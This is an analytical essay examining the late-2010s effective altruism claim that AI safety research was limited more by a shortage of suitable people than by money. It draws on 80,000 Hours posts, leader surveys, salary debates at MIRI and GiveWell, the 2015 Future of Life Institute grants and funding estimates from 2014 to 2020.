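# The late-2010s claim that AI safety was short of talent rather than money

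## What was claimed, who claimed it, and who was meant to act on it

Between about 2015 and 2020, career advisers and organisation leaders in the effective altruism movement held that AI safety was shorter of suitable people than of money. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe harm. Proponents made the same claim about other causes, and most of the figures they cited came from effective altruist organisations in general, only some of which worked on AI.

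### The movement and the field in 2015

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its early work focused mostly on money. GiveWell, its most successful organisation at the time, looked for the charities where a donation would achieve the most, and the movement's most distinctive career path was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Members called the alternative, working on a problem oneself, direct work. In 2011, Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gave career advice to people who wanted to do good through their work.

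Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to the movement, directed grants from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it was granting tens of millions of dollars a year across all its causes, and Todd thought it might eventually give away as much as $8 billion.

AI safety was a very small field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on how to make highly capable AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were university centres that studied several threats to humanity's survival, including AI. A few academics elsewhere and a few researchers at companies such as DeepMind also worked on AI safety. OpenAI's founders announced it two weeks after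 the claim took its best-known form.

### Todd's argument

Benjamin Todd made the case in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, 27 November 2015). He wrote that many people in the movement thought of doing good as finding causes that lacked money and supplying it, and he called this one of the community's "more serious mistakes". He argued that it led people to put too much weight on earning to give and fundraising, and too little on acquiring expertise. It also led them to overlook whole causes, such as foreign policy, where a donor could buy little but a skilled person might achieve a lot.

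Todd put the habit down to the movement's origins. Its early members began by asking how best to spend money, so they looked for funding gaps and found them. His best example was a recent post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which argued that in the long run 50 to 80% of members should earn to give. That estimate relied on the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that a couple of people can run and that can absorb millions of dollars. Todd answered that GiveWell had picked the foundation because it lacked money. The same reasoning, applied to GiveWell itself or to FHI, implies that most people should do direct work.

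The reply works as an objection to the 50 to 80% figure, but it does not by itself establish the opposite conclusion, because FHI is as selective an example as the malaria charity. The argument depends on how many causes fall on each side, and Todd went through the list. He judged that a shortage of people was at least as limiting as a shortage of money in international development, movement building and priority setting, AI safety, the promotion of migration for humanitarian reasons, and biomedical research. For biomedical research, he had asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher, and the lowest answer was around £100,000. For other causes, he relied on conversations and his own impressions.

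Todd allowed exceptions. Cash transfers to very poor people could take almost unlimited money, so he said funding was the main problem for readers who thought nothing did much more good than such transfers. Work to end factory farming also seemed to need money more than talent. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy groups had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to hire them. Todd added that talent could become the greater need if meat substitutes proved the better approach, since companies and universities could pursue those.

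Todd later narrowed the claim. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he described his 2015 argument as applying especially to "meta" causes (building the movement and researching its priorities) and to longtermist ones, which focus on the far future and include AI safety. He thought a surplus of money was less obvious in global health. The original post went further and included even international development among the causes with pressing shortages of people.

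Todd also expected the imbalance to grow over the following two to five years, because money was set to arrive faster than people able to use it well. He thought the imbalance might last much longer.

Todd quoted a similar, earlier remark by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who had said in a 2013 conference call on careers that money did not feel like the movement's greatest need and that GiveWell was "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". After 2015 the idea became a standard part of how the movement described itself. The Effective Altruism Concepts glossary entry *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* presented it as 80,000 Hours' current view of the movement as a whole.

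### Who was meant to act

Todd addressed his advice to the movement's more committed members, especially young people choosing between a lucrative career and direct work. He wanted fewer of them to earn to give, and fewer new fundraising projects. He wanted more people in research, advocacy and entrepreneurship. Besides jobs at EA organisations, he suggested PhDs (especially in economics), think tanks, the civil service and technology start-ups in emerging markets.

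Todd still recommended earning to give to people with an excellent fit for a very high-earning job such as quantitative trading, to people too unsure about causes to commit to one, and to people already some way down that path and doing well. People willing to devote only part of their resources to doing good might also do better to donate, since it is much easier to give away 30% of an income than 30% of a working week.

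When Todd listed the people EA organisations wanted, among them AI safety researchers, managers, operations staff and generalist researchers, he told readers to add "with an effective altruist mindset" to every item. He considered this crucial for motivation, knowledge and fit. This qualification, which received less attention than it deserved, makes each group much smaller.

### What "talent-constrained" meant

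Todd's definition compares two additions to a cause. A cause is talent-constrained, with respect to some skill X, if adding a paid worker with that skill would create much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. He gave it in words only. As an inequality it reads:

ΔP(one paid worker with skill X) ≫ ΔP($w)

Here ΔP is the extra progress the cause makes and w is the worker's salary. If anyone with $w could hire such a worker, the two sides would be equal. The inequality holds only where money is hard to convert into staff. Todd accepted that money can always be converted into staff at some rate. In a talent-constrained cause the rate is poor, because an employer has to offer unusually high pay or wait years while people train.

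*Talent vs. funding constraints*, on the EA Forum, illustrates the test with two imaginary organisations of ten people each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, only just covers its costs, and has heard from several suitable people it cannot afford to hire. Suppose a post at either pays $80,000. Only the rich organisation is talent-constrained, because a gift of $80,000 would add to money it already cannot spend on staff, whereas a suitable researcher would give it a year of research it could not otherwise get. The poor organisation would use the $80,000 to hire one of the people it had heard from, so the gift would do about as much good there as a new worker whose salary someone else covered.

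The test is marginal, meaning that it concerns the value of the next worker and the next dollar, not the average value of staff or money. It applies to one skill at a time, so a research institute may badly need machine learning researchers and have no use for another philosopher. Talent and money can also be short at the same time. Todd said in 2015 that many causes lacked both, and 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, a clarification from November 2018, added that an organisation may be held back by neither. It may instead be limited by the number of people its managers can supervise, or by uncertainty about what to do next.

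The 2018 clarification also included a second definition, which 80,000 Hours and other organisations had sometimes used. Under this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone able to take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The comparison is now with what the candidate could donate rather than with the salary, and potential donations vary enormously between people. The same job could meet the definition for a graduate who might donate $10,000 a year but not for a trader who might donate $1 million. People who used the term "talent-constrained" in these years did not always say which comparison they meant.

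### The case of AI safety

Todd's 2015 post discussed AI safety mostly in one paragraph. He wrote that FHI and CSER had recently raised large academic grants for safety research but might not be able to fill all the positions with talented researchers. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the field through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it estimated was what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who would have liked to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few able people.

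He thought higher pay would not help much because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research. He added in a footnote that a donor could pay ordinary computer scientists who did not care about the risks to study them, but could not easily tell whether their work was any good, because the questions were vague and day-to-day progress was hard to judge. In practice, he believed, only people who cared deeply about the subject were worth hiring.

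This is thin evidence for a claim that many people later repeated. The remark about FHI and CSER was a prediction, hedged with "may", about posts they had not yet filled. The other funders were anonymous. Open Philanthropy's contribution is the most concrete evidence, since it suggests that good proposals ran out before the money did in one grant round. But a single round cannot show whether there were too few able researchers or too few who had heard of the subject.

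Todd also reported that some funders held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem at all. For them, he said, the priority was for someone to demonstrate progress, and earlier demonstrations had brought large increases in funding. This fits the diagnosis less well, because a field in that position needs able people but is also short of money, which donors are withholding until they see results.

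### Three claims behind one phrase

As the phrase "talent gap" spread, it came to mean three different claims that need separate evidence: that leaders would give up large sums to keep their staff, that few people had the skills the work required, and that a typical capable reader could get one of the jobs.

The amount leaders would pay to keep someone applies to people the organisation has already found, tested and trained, and it may be high partly because finding and training them was expensive. 80,000 Hours made this point in the 2018 clarification, saying that a hiring round brings costs, delays and risk, so an organisation can value its recent recruits highly and still be right not to look for more. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, a post by 80,000 Hours from the previous month, also said that an organisation held back by hiring may keep a high bar and take on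 few people.

Skills are scarce when few people outside the organisation have them. For AI, the clarification named particular profiles, such as machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the long-term problem, and people dedicated to the issue who had the expertise and standing for influential government posts. Such scarcity counts against the idea that jobs were easy to get, because the narrower the profile, the harder the post is to fill and the less likely any given reader is to fit it. For job applications in general, the clarification put the typical acceptance rate at roughly 1 to 10%, so an employer three times as keen to hire would accept 3 to 30% and still turn most applicants down.

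*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an applicant who had heard about talent gaps and so expected that a generally capable person would find it relatively easy to get a job at an EA organisation. 80,000 Hours had given mixed advice. Its 2017 article *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* warned that the jobs "aren't for everyone" but, in the same passage, told unsure readers that there was huge value in finding out whether they fitted. Its 2018 article *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* was more cautious, saying that the jobs usually required a rare combination of skills, so people should not necessarily aim for them.

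The hopeful reading may have been closer to the truth in 2015 than in 2018. In a conversation published as *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd recalled that the movement was short of generally talented junior people for a time after large funders arrived. He thought a new graduate without special skills might find it a little harder to get a job in 2020 than in 2016, but he offered no figures. He also said that anyone above a certain level of skill could usually find a job in technical AI safety research. That is consistent with both a severe shortage of talent and hundreds of disappointed applicants, depending on where the level lay.

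### Dates

Todd's post, published on 27 November 2015, drew on a survey in which Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had asked 15 leaders of EA organisations what kinds of people they most needed. 80,000 Hours began a yearly series of such surveys in August 2016, and its *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) gave the first results in March 2017. MIRI, FHI and CSER were among the 16 organisations that took part. 80,000 Hours ran further surveys in August 2017 and June 2018, and published the results in November 2017 and October 2018 respectively. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises the annual meeting of leaders where most of this polling took place, published the fourth survey, from the summer of 2019, on the EA Forum that November. A fifth took place in 2020, but its results were still officially unreleased when Todd summarised part of them in *How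 are resources in EA allocated across issues* (2021). Public criticism grew in October 2018, when commenters asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring so slowly. 80,000 Hours replied on 12 October and published a longer clarification on 12 November. The criticism continued into the spring of 2019, as unsuccessful applicants described their job searches. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the top of the 2015 post and of its reports on the 2017 and 2018 surveys, saying that its use of "talent gaps" had caused some confusion. The report on the 2016 survey has no such notice.

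## Why money was expected to outrun people

Todd forecast that donations would grow much faster than the number of people able to use them, and he offered a theory of why donors could not fix this shortage of people simply by spending more. The forecast covered every cause the movement supported, not just AI safety, but parts of the theory fitted AI safety research better than most other work.

### The forecast

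Todd expected new money from two sources. In his 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, he estimated that people earning to give would donate about ten times as much within a couple of years, because many of them had high earning potential and had only just started their careers. He also expected Open Philanthropy to increase its giving from several tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions over roughly the same period. Karnofsky (2015) had stated a similar ambition ten days earlier in GiveWell's *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be recommending more/larger grants?*, but gave no date. He said Open Philanthropy was putting off larger grants while it chose its focus areas and hired programme staff.

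The size of the fortune made the second forecast plausible. Todd reasoned that $8 billion invested at 5% earns $400 million a year, and that spending the capital over 40 years would add $200 million a year. This overstates the total, because returns fall as the capital is spent. A constant payment that used up $8 billion over 40 years would be about $466 million a year, still many times what Open Philanthropy gave in 2015.

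Todd saw nothing that would expand direct work at a similar pace. Existing staff would gain experience and learn to handle larger budgets, but he doubted that this could produce tenfold growth. The available money might attract newcomers, but they would need time to learn the work and earn funders' trust. In its 2018 clarification, 80,000 Hours said that large funders had entered its priority areas from 2014, and that demand for certain positions had jumped before the supply of people could respond.

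The tenfold figure was the weakest part of the forecast. In the summer of 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 22 donors who were earning to give, all past supporters of 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism, how much they expected to donate. The group was giving $5.6 million a year and expected to give $16.3 million a year in five years' time. A year later, 80,000 Hours updated the figures to $11.1 million and $38.7 million, because Open Philanthropy had begun to fund movement-building organisations, two donors had stopped earning to give, and one large donor planned to give much more. Those projections imply growth of 23 to 28% a year, or roughly a tripling over five years, whereas a tenfold rise in two years would require giving to more than triple each year. The 22 donors were not the whole earning-to-give community, but they included most of the large donors to movement-building organisations.

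80,000 Hours also noted that many of those organisations had been expanding their budgets by more than 50% a year. At that rate a budget grows more than sevenfold in five years, so the organisations' needs would outgrow their existing donors' giving. Open Philanthropy could have covered the difference, but it generally would not provide more than half of an organisation's budget. The same report that announced "significant talent gaps" therefore warned that these organisations could become funding-constrained unless they found new donors. The warning did not concern AI safety research, and by 2021 Todd judged, in an update for 80,000 Hours, that funding had grown faster than the number of people. Still, the proponents' own figures gave reason to doubt the forecast in 2017.

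The forecast also depended on donors remaining donors. Two of the 22 left earning to give for direct work within a year of the first survey, as Todd had urged people like them to do in his post. Each such move reduces donations and adds a worker, so the imbalance would partly correct if enough people took the advice.

A large rise in funding also doesn't make the next dollar worthless. At a meeting of EA leaders in August 2017, 80,000 Hours asked respondents to imagine a well-informed donor who had won a lottery and had to give away all the winnings, and to guess how many times as much good the donor would do with $1 billion as with $100 million. The median of 20 answers was 4.5, so the average dollar in the larger sum would do 45% as much good as the average dollar in the smaller one. These were quick guesses about the movement as a whole, but they suggest that extra money loses value gradually.

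### Why the gap might last

Todd called his long-run arguments speculative. One was that the effective altruism movement had a good record of attracting outside money. GiveWell had won over Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and the investor Peter Thiel had supported MIRI. Philanthropy, government aid and science funding each ran to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the movement had attracted only a small fraction of the money it might. In Todd's experience, drawing on such funds was easier than hiring many people who lacked an effective altruist mindset.

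He also thought the movement appealed disproportionately to people in finance and technology, so it would have plenty of donors. This argument is less convincing for AI safety than for other causes, because the quantitative skills that earn a high salary in technology are close to those needed for safety research. A movement full of programmers therefore has potential researchers as well as potential donors.

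His third argument was that money is fungible, so any donor can fill a funding gap once someone identifies it. A trusted team takes years to assemble, and its members can't switch to another problem overnight. Todd also suggested, more tentatively, that because money moves so easily, large funders can quickly take the best opportunities and leave fewer for other donors. People move slowly, so he thought a skilled person had a better chance of finding valuable work that nobody else was doing.

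Todd acknowledged that the same facts made talent gaps a poor basis for general advice, since any reader can help fill a funding gap but only a few can fill a particular vacancy. Slow training creates another difficulty, which he did not discuss. Someone who starts a PhD in response to a shortage enters the job market five or more years later, along with everyone else who responded to the same shortage. In its 2018 clarification, 80,000 Hours reported that some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell which of the top ones were best. It did not name the positions, and its comment applied to the movement's priority areas generally.

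### Paying for research that is hard to judge

The argument most relevant to AI safety appears in a footnote to the 2015 post, where Todd called it "especially uncertain". It rests on the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do a job, but the agent has different aims and the principal cannot easily see how well the job is being done. Contracts and supervision help, but they take money and time.

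Todd thought a computer scientist who did not care about AI risk would be hard to supervise and might be unable even to guess which lines of work the donor would find important. He divided potential recruits, very roughly, into people who share the donor's values and can be trusted, and everyone else. A donor hires from the first group until it runs out. After that, the donor can stop funding work that is hard to monitor, or pay "much, much more" to align other people's incentives with the donor's goals. Either way, each further dollar buys less progress, and the cause becomes talent-constrained.

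The argument does not apply where a donor can check the results. Anyone can count malaria nets or confirm that a poor family received cash, so those programmes can absorb money without needing like-minded staff. AI safety research in 2015 was at the other extreme, with few agreed problems and few people qualified to judge an answer.

The size of the trusted group depends on what researchers must have in common with the donor. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, set a lower bar than Todd did. In a 2014 LessWrong comment, he said that a researcher needed "some actual interest in the problem space", or they would drift towards whatever suited their own interests or career. A mathematician can find a problem fascinating without worrying about human extinction, so more people would pass Muehlhauser's test than would meet Todd's requirement that they care deeply about the subject. The obstacle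 can also shrink as a field agrees on its problems and trains more people to review solutions, because donors can then judge work by its quality and worry less about motives. Todd's footnote describes a young field well, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent shortage.

A funder could have tested this part of the case directly by paying good computer scientists from outside the movement to work on safety problems and asking specialists to compare their results with those of committed researchers, but Todd reported no such trial.

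### If people are scarce, why not pay them more?

The obvious economic objection is that an organisation that cannot hire enough people can offer higher pay. If higher pay would bring in the missing people, the organisation is really short of money, or of willingness to spend it.

The objection is older than Todd's post. On LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to the movement and to MIRI, VipulNaik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, asked why organisations that said they would turn down large donations to get an outstanding recruit did not offer the recruit that money. He considered five explanations:

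1. The organisation lacks cash. It would give up a hypothetical donation for a recruit, but it cannot turn that donation into a salary today.
2. The people hardly exist.
3. The right people would accept low pay, so a demand for high pay suggests a poor fit.
4. Large differences in pay would damage morale or force the employer to raise everyone's salary.
5. Managers or donors have an irrational dislike of high salaries.

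He found the second explanation unconvincing as it stood. Able people decide whether to apply partly based on pay, so an employer that advertises modest salaries may never hear from them. And if nobody anywhere could do the job, he thought "wishful thinking" described the employer's position better than "talent-constrained".

The replies included unusually direct evidence about AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, ranked the explanations "4, 5, and 2 in that order" and said he spoke from experience. Muehlhauser agreed with the ranking. He admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries at MIRI and that its board had been right to overrule him in two cases. By 2014 his main worry was that donors in the movement might prefer "martyr-ish salaries". So the two people best placed to explain MIRI's hiring put internal pay differences and attitudes to high pay ahead of a lack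 of candidates. A year later, Todd wrote that higher salaries would not help much.

Muehlhauser thought the absence was real, though. Another commenter asked whether MIRI could name anyone it would hire if money were no object, and suggested the mathematician Terence Tao at $10 million a year. Muehlhauser replied that he knew of no leading mathematician who wanted to work on the problem but was holding out for a high salary. He said that if he found one who seemed a good hire, he would ask MIRI's donors to fund that person specifically.

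Muehlhauser also described how hard good recruits were to recognise. He had joined MIRI with no executive experience, and Nate Soares, another successful hire, had learned the relevant logic only months before and had published no research. Muehlhauser wrote that there were probably other people like them, but he did not know what they looked like. Earlier in the discussion, the writer Gwern had made the general point that an employer can easily offer a fortune to applicants at random, but needs people whose ability it can verify. Law firms and investment banks partly solve this problem by starting recruits on ordinary pay and reserving the large rewards for those who prove themselves. A small nonprofit would find this harder, because it has few senior posts to promise and few people free to judge the recruits.

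### What leaders said about pay in 2017

In August 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed EA leaders and asked some of them what they would do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent, and whether side effects were stopping them. It published 16 anonymous answers from EA organisations in general, and the report doesn't indicate which came from AI safety groups.

Five of the 16 said existing staff would resent better-paid newcomers or expect the same rise. One leader said institutional limits capped what the organisation could pay, and people with the relevant skills were lacking anyway. Another could think of nothing reasonable to do with money, because qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought higher pay would look bad to donors and was unlikely to attract the best candidates, because they were also the most altruistic.

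Other answers suggested that money could help. One leader proposed raising salaries and recruiting harder, because they thought many good candidates probably did not know about the jobs. Another listed higher salaries as an option, along with trials for promising researchers. Others would have spent the money on training programmes, university chairs and fellowships, or referral bounties.

Pay limits are the easiest to verify of the obstacles the leaders listed. In their 2020 conversation, Koehler and colleagues discussed laboratories that in effect have to pay an exceptional scientist the same as an ordinary one, so the laboratory gains far more from the exceptional scientist than it pays. Two of the biomedical professors Todd consulted in 2015 valued an especially good researcher in the millions, and some of that value may reflect rigid pay scales as well as scarcity.

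A raise for one person can lead to raises for others even if nobody feels unfairly treated. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked through the question for the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out in the 2014 discussion that every salary falls between the least a worker would accept and the most an employer would pay. Similarly qualified staff can hold out for a high salary once they know the organisation has paid one.

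### The price of one more employee

One respondent to the 2017 survey estimated that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%, and that total costs would rise by about 30% because the organisation would probably raise everyone's pay.

Suppose an organisation with an annual budget of $2 million pays 20 staff $60,000 each and spends the other $800,000 on everything else. A 50% rise for all 20 costs $600,000, which is 30% of the budget and matches the respondent's figure. If 10% more hiring eventually means 10% more staff, the organisation gains two people, each paid $90,000. It spends an extra $780,000 a year in total, or $390,000 for each additional person, which is six and a half times the old salary.

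In general, if an organisation raises all salaries by a fraction r and its staff grows by a fraction g as a result, each additional person costs

C = w(1 + r) + w × r/g

where w is the old salary. The first term is the newcomer's own pay. The second is the newcomer's share of the rises for everyone else, and in this example it accounts for $300,000 of the $390,000. In its 2018 clarification, 80,000 Hours used a milder case, in which ten equally paid staff receive a 10% rise and the organisation gains one recruit. The formula gives a cost of 2.1 times the old salary, close to the doubling that 80,000 Hours described.

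The result depends heavily on how many people respond to higher pay. If the 50% rise enlarged the staff by 30%, each additional person would cost about $190,000. The respondent also thought that better pay might make existing staff 5 to 10% more productive, which for a staff of 20 is equivalent to adding one or two employees. Counting that gain, the original $780,000 buys the equivalent of three or four people, at $195,000 to $260,000 each. These figures all rest on one person's guess, and nobody had measured the response to higher pay.

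Both sides are partly right. At $390,000 per additional person, a $60,000 gift buys less than a sixth of an employee, so a suitable worker whose salary someone else covers is worth far more to the organisation than the salary. That meets Todd's definition of a talent constraint. But a large enough donation would still let the organisation hire someone, as the objection predicts. The organisation should raise salaries to do so if another employee is worth $500,000 a year to it, but not if that employee is worth $200,000.

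### The cost that salaries leave out

Higher pay may bring more candidates, but someone still has to choose and train them. Two years before Todd's post, GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* answered readers who wondered why an organisation with money to hire was not growing faster. GiveWell explained that hiring takes up senior staff's time now in exchange for an uncertain gain in capacity later. It could take six to twelve months or more from the start of a search to the new hire's first day. Some recruits, including people on trial, had taken up more staff time than they saved.

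GiveWell had found CVs and short interviews almost no help in hiring. Some of its outstanding employees had looked borderline on paper, and some candidates who looked excellent had turned out to be a poor fit. It preferred to try people out on real work, but its senior staff first had to do that kind of work so that they could set a suitable task and recognise a good result. At times, a lack of suitable work to assign held up hiring.

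GiveWell had found it much easier to turn money into work when it could define the task clearly and when the task resembled jobs done elsewhere, which made a candidate's record informative. Bookkeeping and simple web development met both conditions, but GiveWell's own research met neither. By Todd's account, AI safety research in 2015 also met neither. Karnofsky told a reader that he did not believe pay had held GiveWell back, though he could not say how GiveWell would have acted with more money.

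This is a better answer to the salary objection than saying that suitable people do not exist, but it also weakens Todd's advice. If senior staff have no time to train anyone, another applicant helps them no more than another dollar would, unless the applicant needs little training. In its October 2018 post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours suggested thinking of a small organisation as having a limited number of hiring slots each year. Higher pay could then attract better people without increasing the number of slots.

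### Whose pay was competitive?

Labour economics offers a stricter test than Todd's. An employer has a talent shortage only if it offers competitive pay and still cannot find the people it needs. If an organisation pays well below the market, its difficulty in hiring does not show that suitable people are rare.

Low pay also affects some candidates more than others. A recent graduate may give up little by joining a nonprofit, while an experienced manager or machine learning researcher may give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and have a mortgage and children to support. An employer that pays both modestly can end up with too many junior applicants and too few senior ones. People already devoted to the cause might accept 60% of a market salary as readily as 90%. If so, a moderate raise would add few of them and would mostly attract people with heavier financial commitments or better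 alternatives.

Companies that build AI have since tried paying far more. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* cites the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to OpenAI researchers. Such bidding moves experts between employers but doesn't create new experts. Moving existing experts might have been enough for AI safety in 2015, because almost every capable machine learning researcher was working on something else, and each one who switched would have enlarged the field.

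To investigate whether candidates would have switched jobs for higher pay, employers could have compared their salaries with what candidates earned elsewhere, asked people who turned down offers why, and counted qualified applicants before and after a pay rise. The report on the 2017 survey contains no salary comparisons, and its only estimate of how higher pay would affect hiring is one respondent's guess.

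## Funding records and the size of the field, 2014 to 2020

Grant records and financial accounts test the claim more directly than forecasts or theory do. The figures in this section cover AI safety only, not effective altruist organisations in general. They support the claim better for 2017 and 2018 than for 2015, when Todd made it.

### The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants

In January 2015, after a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015) announced that people anywhere in the world could apply and that most of the money would go to technical research. In *AI grant results*, FLI president Tegmark (2015) reported about 300 applications for about $100 million in total. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals.

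FLI planned to spend only $6 million of Musk's gift in this round, at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely in case good proposals went unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, and concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising ones. Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million from it. After the review panel's last meeting in June, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

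The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* named 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI strategy and policy. FLI kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for the areas that later looked most promising. About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the awards totaled about 7% of the money requested.

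In his 80,000 Hours post, Todd described Open Philanthropy's contribution as the amount needed to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. That is a fair account of how the round ended, but it omits that money had run short first. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the extra projects without its grant. It also worried that rejecting talented applicants for lack of money might put them off AI safety research.

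### Many rejections and too few good applicants

A grantmaker, like an employer, can reject most applicants and still be short of good ones. Readers therefore can't conclude much from FLI's 260 or so rejections without knowing how good the rejected proposals were.

Some of the evidence suggests that strong proposals were scarce. FLI had polled its reviewers and given Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer "very strong" ones than the estimate implied. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 winning projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open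 Philanthropy might have funded them directly, though Dewey had little confidence in these judgments. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some researchers might present work they would have done anyway as safety research. Todd raised the same difficulty in his footnote about paying people who do not share a donor's aims.

Other evidence suggests that the panel could have funded more good work. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The sample is small and the researchers wrote the reports themselves, but the reports show no obvious sharp drop in quality below the original cut-off.

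Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Open Philanthropy believed those ten would have dropped out without him. Four of them won grants, a success rate close to the overall one of 37 winners from roughly 75 finalists. Amodei also sat on the review panel, so the second judgment was not independent of the first. Still, the fact that one extra reader could find four winners among proposals close to rejection also suggests that the first round may have rejected others that could have won.

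The small grants probably discouraged some able people. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did withdraw between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants were part of the reason, and that this might explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances in AI. Many of the winning projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The competition therefore could not show how many good researchers would have moved into AI safety for a properly funded post.

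### Spending and researchers by year

The fullest contemporary estimate of spending is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar on the website of the research project AI Impacts. He added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe from superintelligent machines. In 2014, FHI and MIRI did almost all of this work and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes, and together they spent about $6.6 million that year. He called his figure for 2017 "a very loose guess".

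Farquhar tried to count money in the year people spent it rather than when a donor promised it. He assumed, for example, that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016 and most of the rest later. He left out mainstream computer science that might be useful for safety, such as methods for verifying software.

By his headcounts, the best-known technical safety teams employed about a dozen people in all at the end of 2016. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had about one each at most.

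The table lists Farquhar's estimates, Open Philanthropy's awards to four recipients, and the figures in MIRI's fundraising posts. It shows each award in full in the year Open Philanthropy made it, although most recipients spent the money over several years. MIRI's research staff include engineers from 2017 onwards, and the figures for 2017 and 2018 are calculated from its later reports.

| Year | Spending on AI safety (Farquhar) | Open Philanthropy awards to FLI, the Berkeley centre, OpenAI and MIRI | MIRI's spending | Researchers |
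|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M | None listed | No figure | No figure |
| 2015 | $3.28M | FLI $1.19M | No figure | MIRI 3 in summer, 2 more about to start |
| 2016 | $6.56M | Berkeley centre $5.56M over 5 years; MIRI $0.5M | $1.73M | MIRI 7; DeepMind 3–4; OpenAI and Google Brain 0.5–1.5 |
| 2017 | $10.5M (forecast) | OpenAI $30M over 3 years; MIRI $3.75M over 3 years | $2.1M | MIRI about 11 |
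| 2018 | No estimate | None listed | About $3.5M | MIRI about 13 |
| 2019 | No estimate | MIRI $2.65M over 2 years; Berkeley centre $0.2M over 2 years | About $6M | MIRI 19 |
| 2020 | No estimate | MIRI $7.7M | $6.8M (projected) | MIRI 20 in February |

Spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, but a shortage of either money or people could explain the rise. New grants may have allowed people who had been waiting for funds to start work, or new researchers may have given donors a use for money they already had. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many capable people lacked funding each year, and how many funded posts lacked capable people to fill them. Todd's definition depends on what one more dollar or one more researcher would have achieved, which the spending totals also can't show.

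Dollar figures also exaggerate the growth in research. Farquhar allowed about $300,000 a year for each industry researcher, including overheads and computing. He pointed out that a researcher who moved from a thinly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his estimates, whether or not they achieved more. Several key researchers had recently moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI.

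### What the largest donor paid for

The largest award in the table added less to safety research than its size suggests. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that worked mostly on advancing AI in general. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the funding, and Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. The blogger Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. At $10 million a year, it also nearly matched Farquhar's forecast for the entire field. Counting all of it as safety spending would almost double the apparent size of the field without showing how many safety researchers it paid for.

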